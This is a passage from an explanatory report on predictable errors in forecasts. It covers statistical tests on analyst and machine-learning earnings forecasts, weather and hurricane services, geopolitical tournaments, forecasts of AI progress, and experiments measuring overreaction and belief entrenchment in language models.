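to predict next year's earnings. The error-on-revision coefficient is then

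b = [(1 − ρ²)p − ρ(ρ − q)N] / [(1 − ρ²)V + (1 + ρ² − 2ρq)N].

The penalty appears only in the first term of the numerator, where it raises the coefficient towards underreaction. The second term lowers the coefficient if the noise is less persistent than the underlying earnings. For example, if ρ = 0.9, q = 0, V = 1 and N = 0.5, the denominator is 0.19 + 0.905 = 1.095. Without a penalty, the numerator is −0.405 and the coefficient is about −0.37. With a penalty of 3, the numerator is 0.57 − 0.405 = 0.165 and the coefficient is about +0.15.

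The same forecaster can therefore underreact or overreact, depending on the penalty and the series. Analysts might overreact about capital spending because their signals about it are noisier, rather than because of wishful thinking.

### Three supporting tests

Frank and colleagues varied the learning rate in gradient boosting, which sets how much each new tree changes the forecast. A lower rate means stronger regularization.

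| Learning rate | Coefficient | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.675 | 2.242 |
| 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 0.058 | 0.901 |
| 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.907 |
| 0.3 | −0.012 | 0.923 |
| 0.4 | −0.040 | 0.946 |

This is the best of the three tests, because nothing else about the program changed. The most accurate version, with a rate of 0.1, fails the test. The version with a rate of 0.3 passes, but its squared error is 2.4% higher. The conflict between accuracy and passing is mild, though, because at 0.2 the coefficient is barely distinguishable from zero and the squared error rises by less than 1%. For ridge regression, the coefficient rose only from 0.001 to 0.006 as the penalty increased from 0.1 to 40.

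The formula implies more overreaction for companies with noisier signals. Frank and colleagues used a company's youth and heavy spending on research and development as signs of noise. The analysts' coefficient was 0.049 for younger companies and 0.139 for older ones, and gradient boosting's was 0.026 and 0.069. The results for research spending are in the same direction. Several psychological theories also imply that overreaction depends on the series, and people in the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues overreacted more when persistence was low. Frank and colleagues' argument that psychological biases would normally be uniform across companies is therefore too strong.

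Free software made machine learning much easier to use from about 2013, and analysts with technical training probably adopted it first. Frank and colleagues found the LinkedIn profiles of 858 analysts and classified 173 of them as technically trained, based on their degrees and stated skills.

| Analysts | Coefficient before 2013 | Coefficient after 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically trained | 0.020 | −0.147 | −0.167 |
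| Others | 0.107 | −0.014 | −0.121 |

Frank and colleagues argue that machine learning replaced the heavy, informal shrinkage of manual forecasting with something milder, and they regard the larger change among technically trained analysts as strong support for this explanation. But the two groups' changes differ by only 0.046. If the four estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.10, so chance could easily explain it. The size of the change is also puzzling, because the machine forecasts had one-year coefficients between 0.006 and 0.058, and analysts who copied such methods should have ended up near those values, not at −0.147. Nobody knows which analysts used machine learning.

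A March 2025 draft of the paper reached the opposite conclusion about the 173 technically trained analysts. It reported that in forecasts made 12 to 23 months ahead, they overreacted less than the other analysts after 2013. It also attributed the programs' overreaction mainly to biases in their training data. The comparison of analysts therefore adds little support to either explanation.

### A forecaster who ignores earlier signals

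In the worked example, the forecaster uses only the latest signal. This produces a coefficient of −0.37 even without a penalty, so regularization cannot be the cause.

Suppose last year's signal was 2 and this year's is 1, both measured from the long-run average. Last year the forecaster expected next year's earnings to be 0.9 × 0.6 × 2, or 1.08. The new forecast is 0.6 × 1, or 0.60, a downward revision of 0.48. But last year's high signal is still evidence that underlying earnings are high. The best forecast from both signals is 0.99, so the forecaster has lowered the forecast much too far.

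A forecaster who knew the parameters and combined all past signals in the best way, using a procedure called the Kalman filter, would have unpredictable errors and pass the test. With the same numbers as before, one can compare how accurately different forecasters predict next year's underlying earnings:

| Forecaster | Weight on latest signal | Coefficient | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
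| Latest signal only, no penalty | 0.60 | −0.37 | 0.46 |
| Latest signal only, penalty of 2.13 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Latest signal only, penalty of 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| All signals, best weights | 0.38 | 0 | 0.36 |

Two of these four forecasters pass the test. One is the most accurate. The other passes only because its two faults cancel out, and its squared error is larger than that of the forecaster with a coefficient of −0.37. So a coefficient of zero doesn't prove that a forecast is good, and ranking forecasters by how close their coefficients are to zero can put them in the wrong order.

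The table also shows that a penalty doesn't help a forecaster who knows the parameters. Shrinkage helps only when the forecaster has to estimate them from limited data, as real forecasters do. Frank and colleagues' main point then still holds, and sensible forecasters can fail the test. Ridge regression gives the same answer as starting from the belief that coefficients are probably close to zero and then updating with Bayes' rule. If that belief is right on average across many forecasting problems, the errors are unpredictable on average too. In any single problem, though, a researcher with the full record may find a pattern in the errors, as with the rational learners that Farmer and colleagues simulated.

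A failed test is evidence that someone who knew the pattern could have improved the forecasts. It doesn't show whether the cause was psychology, a deliberate penalty or neglected information, and a program's failure doesn't prove that analysts fail for the same reason. The improvement may also be small. Even with hindsight, correcting the one-year forecasts for their revisions would have reduced the squared error by less than 1% for the analysts and by about 0.3% for gradient boosting. Removing the analysts' average optimism, which the regressions leave out, would have reduced the analysts' squared error by almost 5%.

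## Weather services and forecasting tournaments: what scoring corrects and what it does not

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained, while an equity analyst waits months to learn whether an earnings forecast was right. By the time the weather forecaster sees the result, he or she has made more forecasts of the same kind. If practice and feedback can remove predictable errors, they should do so in weather services.

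One day's weather cannot show that 30% was wrong, but over many days it should rain on about 30% of those with a 30% forecast. Forecasts that meet this condition are *calibrated*. The usual score for probabilities is the **Brier score**, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p should expect a score of

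q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance of rain expects a score of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Contests that reward only the winner lack this property, so forecasters can have a reason to exaggerate.

### Rain forecasts

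The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its rain forecasts since 1965. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that some of its forecasters and some of the public resisted at first. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reviewed the Service's routine forecasts and several experiments, and concluded that weather forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. In one sample, the forecasts' squared error was about 31% lower than it would have been if they had always given the average frequency of rain.

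Frequent feedback makes this kind of error easy to find. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on days when the true chance is 30%. After 64 such forecasts, the standard error of the observed frequency is about √(0.2 × 0.8/64), or 5 points, so the 10-point gap is two standard errors. A forecaster on daily duty might make 64 such forecasts within a year. Most panelists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters answer far fewer surveys than that.

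Practice at one question may not carry over to a slightly different one. From November 1972 to March 1973, Murphy and Winkler asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five rain gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at any gauge is also rain in the area, so the area probability can't be lower than the highest of the five. It was lower in 59 of 770 forecasts. In 685 it exactly equalled the highest, which would be correct only if rain never fell elsewhere in the area without also falling at that gauge. The forecasters did much better on the more familiar question of the average probability of rain at a point in the area. In 86% of cases, their answer exactly matched the average of their five gauge probabilities. Murphy and Winkler did not yet have the rainfall data, so this part of the experiment shows that the area forecasts were illogical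 but doesn't measure how inaccurate they were.

Commercial forecasts were less well calibrated. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 14 months of forecasts from the company's website for 42 US locations. When the site gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% roughly matched how often it rained.

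The likely cause is a software tool. The company's forecasters changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing probabilities directly. A program then adjusted the other figures as little as possible to fit the new description. The program counted anything below 30% as dry, so it seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same forecast. Bickel and Kim base this explanation on correspondence with the company, though a wish to avoid surprising people with rain might also push low probabilities up.

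Anyone who knew about the error could have corrected it. Reading "20%" as 5.5% would have reduced the Brier score on those days by 29%, from 0.073 to 0.052. But the company did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim had to copy them from the website every day. Outsiders who hadn't done the same had no record from which to work out the correction.

The human forecasters still seem to have added a good deal of skill. They rarely changed the computer forecasts for more than six days ahead, and the raw forecasts for eight and nine days ahead were worse than always stating the average frequency of rain. Those raw forecasts often gave a 60% chance of rain and almost never 50%.

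### Weather forecasts that move in a predictable direction

Calibrated forecasts can still have predictable revisions. Suppose it rains on 40% of all days with a 40% forecast, but on 50% of those whose forecast had been 20% the day before, and on 30% of those whose forecast had been 60%. The 40% forecasts are calibrated, yet each should have moved further from the previous day's forecast. *Efficient probability sequences* (Regnier, 2014) extends Nordhaus's test of successive revisions to such probabilities.

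In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) tested whether betting prices predict revisions to official forecasts. On the Kalshi exchange, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a city's high falls within a certain range. If the contracts for 82–83°F, 84–85°F and 86–87°F cost 25, 50 and 25 cents, the market's average forecast is 84.5°F. Crosier compared these averages with the National Blend of Models, the Weather Service's calibrated combination of computer forecasts, on 7,590 city-days in seven US cities.

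When the market was 1°F above the Blend, the Blend's next hourly revision raised its forecast by 0.04°F on average. By its last update on the morning in question, the Blend had closed about 15% of the gap. The revisions were therefore only slightly predictable. A typical disagreement of 1.5°F was followed by an average revision of 0.06°F toward the market, while a typical revision was 0.43°F. Disagreement with the market thus accounts for about 2% of the variation in hourly revisions.

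The Blend's accuracy left more room for improvement. In the first hour of trading, the day before the temperature was recorded, the market's typical error was 2.4°F, about 10% lower than the Blend's 2.7°F. Crosier then combined six public forecasts, re-estimating their weights each day using only past days, and the market's lead over this combination was just 3%. Most of the Blend's disadvantage therefore came from missing information that was already in other public forecasts, which a user could have added in real time without looking at the market.

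The combination may trail the market partly because it is slow to use new observations. One of its six forecasts updates every hour with the latest readings from weather stations. Without that forecast, the market's lead on the final morning would have been 6.4% instead of 3.0%. The market also had no clear advantage in Miami, where the temperature is easy to predict.

A service's early forecasts can also be more biased than its late ones. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) examines a heatwave warning service whose district-wide forecasts were too high, especially at longer lead times. The service therefore tended to lower its forecasts as the day approached, and often cancelled warnings at the peak of the warm weather. Its forecasters noticed the cancellations and described the forecasts as flip-flopping, although much of the movement was downward.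 Checking only the final forecast would have missed most of this bias.

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts a storm's position and wind speed every six hours and checks those forecasts afterwards, as its *Forecast Verification* page describes. Its track forecasts for the 2024 Atlantic season were the most accurate on record at every range from 12 hours to five days, according to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* (2025). But the Center also has a reason to revise too little, since its forecasts must stay fairly steady from one to the next to keep the public's confidence, as Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues explain in *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (2024). *Spare change* (2015) warns that people may stop trusting forecasts that keep changing, and that emergency managers may have to redo their plans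 each time.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko considered the same penalty for revisions among economists. Suppose new data justify moving the expected track 60 miles west, but the Center moves it only 40 miles to avoid alarming people with a forecast that may change six hours later. The next revision will then probably be another 20 miles west. This apparently reduces accuracy only slightly, since Zelinsky and colleagues report that the official forecasts are at least as accurate as the best computer models. Someone who wants the public to follow evacuation orders might not choose to remove the error.

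*Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times* applied tests of this kind to the Center's probabilities of strong winds and found that they could be improved with the predictors already in use. Smoothing may contribute, because the Center generates these probabilities from 1,000 alternative scenarios that start from the official forecast, according to a 2022 presentation to the World Meteorological Organization. The largest misses seem instead to occur because forecasters still find it hard to judge when a storm will suddenly strengthen and by how much. In 2020, for example, Hurricane Iota reached 135 knots when the forecast 36 hours earlier had been 105.

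### Small updates and excess movement

Geopolitical forecasting tournaments apply the same scoring to questions such as whether a government will fall by a certain date. The best known began in 2011 as a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It produced the first **superforecasters**, people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Participants could revise their probabilities until the outcome was known.

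*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate participants in that tournament updated often and by small amounts. Less accurate participants tended to stick with their first answer or to make rare, large changes. This correlation doesn't prove that making smaller updates would improve someone's accuracy, because people who update often may also follow the news more closely.

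The finding may seem to conflict with the idea that rational forecasts move in irregular jumps. But many tournament questions have a deadline, and for these a long series of small steps can be correct. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of falling in each of the next three months. The chance that it falls at some point is 27.1%. If it survives the first month the chance drops to 19%, and after the second to 10%. A forecaster who lowers the number every month isn't underreacting, because each time there was also a 10% chance of having to raise it to 100%. The average revision in the first month is

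0.9 × (19 − 27.1) + 0.1 × (100 − 27.1) = 0.

To tell sensible updating from excessive updating, Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare how much a forecaster's probability moves with how much uncertainty it removes. They measure movement by the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If p is today's probability and p′ tomorrow's, a rational forecaster's p′ equals p on average, and therefore

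average of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′).

The left side is the expected movement and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Over many questions, the two should be equal.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, where uncertainty is 0.25. A clue then arrives that should move the probability to either 80% or 20%, each equally likely, and later the outcome becomes known. The table compares forecasters who respond to the clue correctly, too little, and too much.

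| Probability after the clue | Movement at the clue | Expected movement at the outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% (too little) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 80% or 20% (correct) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% (too much) | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Only the correct response produces movement equal to the initial uncertainty of 0.25. The test's great advantage for political news is that no one has to judge how informative the clue was.

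Movement equals initial uncertainty only on average, so we can learn little from a single question. The two differ considerably in a pair of real forecast sequences that Regnier reproduces. As Hurricane Sandy approached in 2012, the probability of strong winds in New York on 29 October went from 14% to 31%, 42%, 80% and 92%, and the winds came. Total movement was 0.21, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.12. The website FiveThirtyEight's probability that Republicans would win the US Senate that year went from 42.5% to 55%, 47.5%, 19.8%, 8.1% and 4.7%, and they lost. Total movement was 0.12, half the initial uncertainty of 0.24.

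Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to individual forecasters in a geopolitical tournament and found too much movement in their forecasts. This resembles the overreaction of individuals in economic surveys, although it could also come from random changes of mind. A forecaster who moves from 50% to 60% and back without learning anything adds 0.02 to total movement.

The two studies are compatible. Moving from 30% to 50% in one step adds 0.04 to a forecaster's movement, but moving in four equal steps adds only 0.01. Forecasters who update in small steps should therefore show less excess movement, unless they keep changing direction. Frequent scoring evidently didn't remove the excess for the average participant, but it helped organizers find better forecasters.

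### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within months. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 of them, along with 80 experts, about threats to humanity, including AI. The organizers rewarded accuracy, but many outcomes would not be known for years. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that both groups had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

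| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' probability of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84.

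The participants underestimated progress in some technologies but overestimated it in others. Superforecasters expected renewable hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither did better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or figures that change slowly.

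A good record on earlier questions did not give superforecasters an advantage over experts here. Selecting people by score can find those who weigh political news well, but the scores were little help in identifying who could predict how fast AI would improve. Participants also waited up to three years to learn that they had been wrong.

### One surprise or a lasting bias

If the four AI results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the participants made all these forecasts in the same few months of 2022, and the same improvement in language models probably explains all four results. If any advance large enough to win Olympiad gold would also have produced the other three, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts,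 and an event with an 8.6% chance is not very surprising. The four misses are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and only later forecasts can show whether the error lasted.

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for a general audience, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the outcomes:

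| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
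| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, although the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench and public concern, and clearly too low for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

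Some of the written explanations suggest why. For Cybench, several people expected the test to be hard instead of extending the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might look dangerous. For revenue, the survey gave an outdated starting figure. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, while the companies' revenue grew almost fivefold.

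Adding 10 points to each of the four percentage forecasts for benchmarks would have reduced their total squared error by about 20%, but the average miss would have stayed at about 10 points. The correction would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld and worsened those for SWE-bench and FrontierMath. The choice of 10 points also relies on hindsight.

This survey is evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI, but its participants were not typical. The AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that could outperform people at every task by 2030. Their success therefore does not show that superforecasters or more sceptical experts had learned from 2022.

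*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts that is better evidence on that point. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct solutions.

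This result is some evidence of a lasting bias, but it also overstates that bias. The best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall, so a forecast for 2030 can turn out to be too low as early as 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until the end of 2030. If five of ten such forecasts are too low and five are too high, the first few to resolve will all be ones that were too low. The Olympiad question has the same asymmetry. The AI Digest survey avoids it because its questions covered a single year that is now over, and its record is more balanced.

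The latest revisions are upward too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, from April and May 2026, which repeated a question from the first survey about AI's impact by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual answers moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

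The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already more than four fifths of the rise that the median expert had forecast by the end of the year.

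The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel had not answered this question before, so these dates are a baseline for later comparisons. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of several kinds of forecasts, found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years.

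Under Nordhaus's test, repeated revisions in the same direction would indicate underreaction. But all the revisions here concern one development, and people who learn sensibly but slowly from a long trend can also revise in one direction for years, as interest-rate forecasters may have done. Anyone who responded by moving every AGI date a few years earlier would be assuming that the next surprise will resemble the last ones. For short-range questions, starting from the current trend is a better-tested option. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat that method.

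## Language models in forecasting experiments

A language model first learns from a large collection of text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using example answers and people's ratings of its replies. Neither stage has to involve forecasting, but users can still give the model past figures or news articles and ask what will happen next. In an experiment, researchers control what information the model receives, so they can study how it turns that information into a forecast. Sometimes they also know the best possible forecast and can compare the model's forecast with it.

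### Overreaction to recent values

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model of moderate size, on the experiment in which Afrouzi and colleagues had found that people overreact most when persistence is low. The model received 40 past values of an artificial series as text and forecast how much the series would change over the next one and two periods. It then forecast again after the series advanced by one value. The model therefore forecast each value twice, which is enough to run the error-on-revision test.

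The table shows the coefficients at each level of persistence for the original model, for the model under two changes to the instructions, and for the model after further training. The last column gives the coefficient of a rule that always predicts no change, which is −(1 − ρ)/2.

| Persistence (ρ) | Original model | Told to be rational | Warned about the bias | After fine-tuning | No-change rule |
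|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 | −0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 | 0 |

The original model overreacted at every degree of persistence, and most strongly when persistence was low, as people do. When persistence is 0, past values don't help predict the next one, so the best forecast is the long-run average of zero. After a value of 30, the model should have predicted a fall of 30. A rule of always predicting no change would forecast 30 again, and the model's coefficient is close to that rule's. Gao and colleagues asked for changes rather than values because people seem to start from the latest value, but this wording may have kept the model's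 forecasts near that value. That would not explain why the model also overreacted at persistence 1, where predicting no change is the best possible forecast.

The coefficient doesn't measure the size of the mistakes. At persistence 0, the model's one-period forecasts should not have varied at all, but they had a standard deviation of 18.9. The noise in the series had a standard deviation of 20, so the lowest achievable mean squared error was 20², or 400. The variation in the forecasts added 18.9², or about 357, which nearly doubled the error.

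### Larger models and longer horizons

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran the same experiment on three large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three smaller ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash). All six date from 2023 or 2024 and are now several generations old. Bini and colleagues gave the models charts instead of lists of numbers, and compared the true persistence of each series with the persistence that the forecasts implied.

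The large models were nearly rational in forecasts one period ahead. The smaller models' forecasts implied too much persistence, especially when the true persistence was low. The large models made the same mistake five periods ahead. If 60% of a change carries over each period, about 8% of it (0.6⁵) remains after five periods. A forecast that 33% will remain implies a persistence of 0.8.

This measure can exaggerate the errors in long-range forecasts. In a series with no persistence, a forecast that keeps 1% of the latest value after five periods implies a persistence of 0.40, because 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. The large models' errors at the low end of the range may therefore have been small.

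When Bini and colleagues told the large models what kind of equation generated the series, their one-period forecasts became biased too. Afrouzi and colleagues had found that a similar explanation made no difference to people.

Size may explain why Qwen3-32B did worse than the large models even at short horizons, but the two experiments also differed in how they presented the data and in the output they required. Neither tested the leading models of 2026.

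### Instructions and fine-tuning

Telling Qwen3-32B that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference. Describing the bias and asking the model to avoid it helped more, but mainly when persistence was high. In Bini and colleagues' tests of 12 models, an instruction to be rational also had a small effect, raising the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs by about 3 percentage points.

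Gao and colleagues then tried *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They used about 30,000 examples, each pairing a series with the correct forecast. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters, which cost a few hundred dollars. On new series, the coefficients ranged from −0.073 at persistence 0 to −0.003 at persistence 0.8, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

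The forecasts also improved. At persistence 0, the standard deviation of the one-period forecasts fell from 18.9 to 4.0, which implies a squared error of about 416, close to the best possible 400. The two-period forecasts remained poor, averaging 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1 when the right answer was always zero. Such erratic early forecasts pull the coefficient towards zero, as with ridge regression in the company earnings data, so the fine-tuned model passed the test partly because its two-period forecasts were bad.

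The test series were new, but they had the same six levels of persistence and the same amount of noise as the training series. The result doesn't show that the model would handle a different kind of series better.

### Training on outcomes instead of correct forecasts

For the artificial series, Gao and colleagues could calculate the correct forecast, which is 30 when the persistence is 0.6 and the latest value is 50. Nobody knows the correct forecast for a share's return, so in a second test they used the actual return as the target. They gave the model 12 months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. They fine-tuned the model on data from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop, and tested it on 2016 to 2024.

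The unpredictable part of these returns averages out over enough examples, but it is large. In the test period, monthly returns had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, and a return 10 points higher in one month tended to be followed by a return only about 0.5 points lower in the next. A model trained on outcomes also learns the pattern of the training years, which may not last.

Before fine-tuning, each extra point of return in the latest month raised the forecast by 0.39 points. The instruction to be rational increased this to 0.43, and the warning reduced it to 0.23. After fine-tuning, an extra point lowered the forecast by 0.12 points. The model had learned that returns tend to reverse slightly, which they also did in the test period.

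The fine-tuned model predicted reversals more than twice as strong as the real ones, so Gao and colleagues are too generous in describing the bias as corrected. A forecast one point higher went with a return only 0.14 points higher, and the forecasts accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in returns. Fine-tuning also seems to have introduced a new error. The fine-tuned model's forecasts averaged 2.9% a month, while actual returns and the original model's forecasts both averaged 1.1%.

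### The Martingale Score

Researchers can also check whether changes in a model's probabilities are predictable, even without knowing the outcome. As with the tournament questions, a rational probability equals the average of its possible next values, so nobody can predict its next change from its present level. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression:

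change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + noise.

The score is the slope M, which should be zero. Suppose a model starts at 80% on half the questions and at 20% on the other half. After a step of reasoning, its answers average 82% and 18%. The starting beliefs differ by 60 points and the changes, +2 and −2, differ by 4 points, so M is 4/60, or about 0.07. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. If the answers had averaged 74% and 26%, M would be −0.2.

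Researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on three tasks. The models answered forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments, and decided whether an AI conference should accept a paper, given its reviews. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the models' written reasoning and estimated the probability that the step expressed.

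When a single model reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instruction. The average score for one step was 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for opinions. At the forecasting average, 0.037 before rounding, probabilities of 20% and 80% would move to about 7% and 93% after ten steps. Asking the models to think critically lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

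Setups with scores further from zero also made less accurate forecasts. The typical Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a score of zero and slightly above 0.25 at a score of 0.04. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. This doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the inaccuracy, since a weak model could be both entrenched and inaccurate for other reasons.

A positive score can also have a harmless cause, such as reasoning that corrects overly cautious first answers. Suppose a model's first answers are 40% and 60%, and further reasoning moves them to 20% and 80%, which are the true frequencies. The Martingale Score is 2, far higher than any in the study, but the expected Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16.

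Something similar may happen in systems trained to forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked the probabilities that two such systems recorded while they researched questions. One system's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 on 229 questions as its confidence rose. Across the tests, though, higher confidence did not always mean better forecasts.

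### Measurement noise and newer models

The score also depends on how accurately researchers can measure a belief. If the model that reads the reasoning happens to put a belief too high at one step, its next reading will probably be lower, even if the belief hasn't changed. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that a perfectly rational forecaster would then have an average score of

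−(variance of the noise)/(variance of true beliefs + variance of the noise).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the score is −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. Noise therefore cannot explain the positive scores He and colleagues found, and the true scores may be higher. Akke and colleagues remove the distortion by using the belief from one step earlier, whose measurement error is unrelated to the errors in later beliefs. In a simulation of a rational forecaster, this changed the score from −0.035 to 0.002.

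Their study is also the closest to a replication on 2026 models. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on problems such as finding the best ingredients and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, the tested model chose a few experiments and received their results. A smaller model then used the tested model's written reasoning to estimate the probability it assigned to each ingredient being part of the best combination.

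All five models overreacted to the results. Their scores were negative even after the correction for noise, and their beliefs moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Augenblick and Rabin had used this comparison to test human forecasters. The first results moved the models' beliefs about three times as much as later ones. The models overreacted even when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, so wrong ideas about chemistry cannot be the only cause.

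The two studies are compatible. In the study by He and colleagues, models mostly reasoned about information they already had, while Akke and colleagues gave them new data in every round. A model can reinforce its first opinion as it reasons and still give new evidence too much weight. Panelists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters also make both errors. But choosing chemical experiments differs from forecasting inflation or elections, so the evidence that newer models overreact in ordinary forecasting remains indirect.

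### When more news makes forecasts worse

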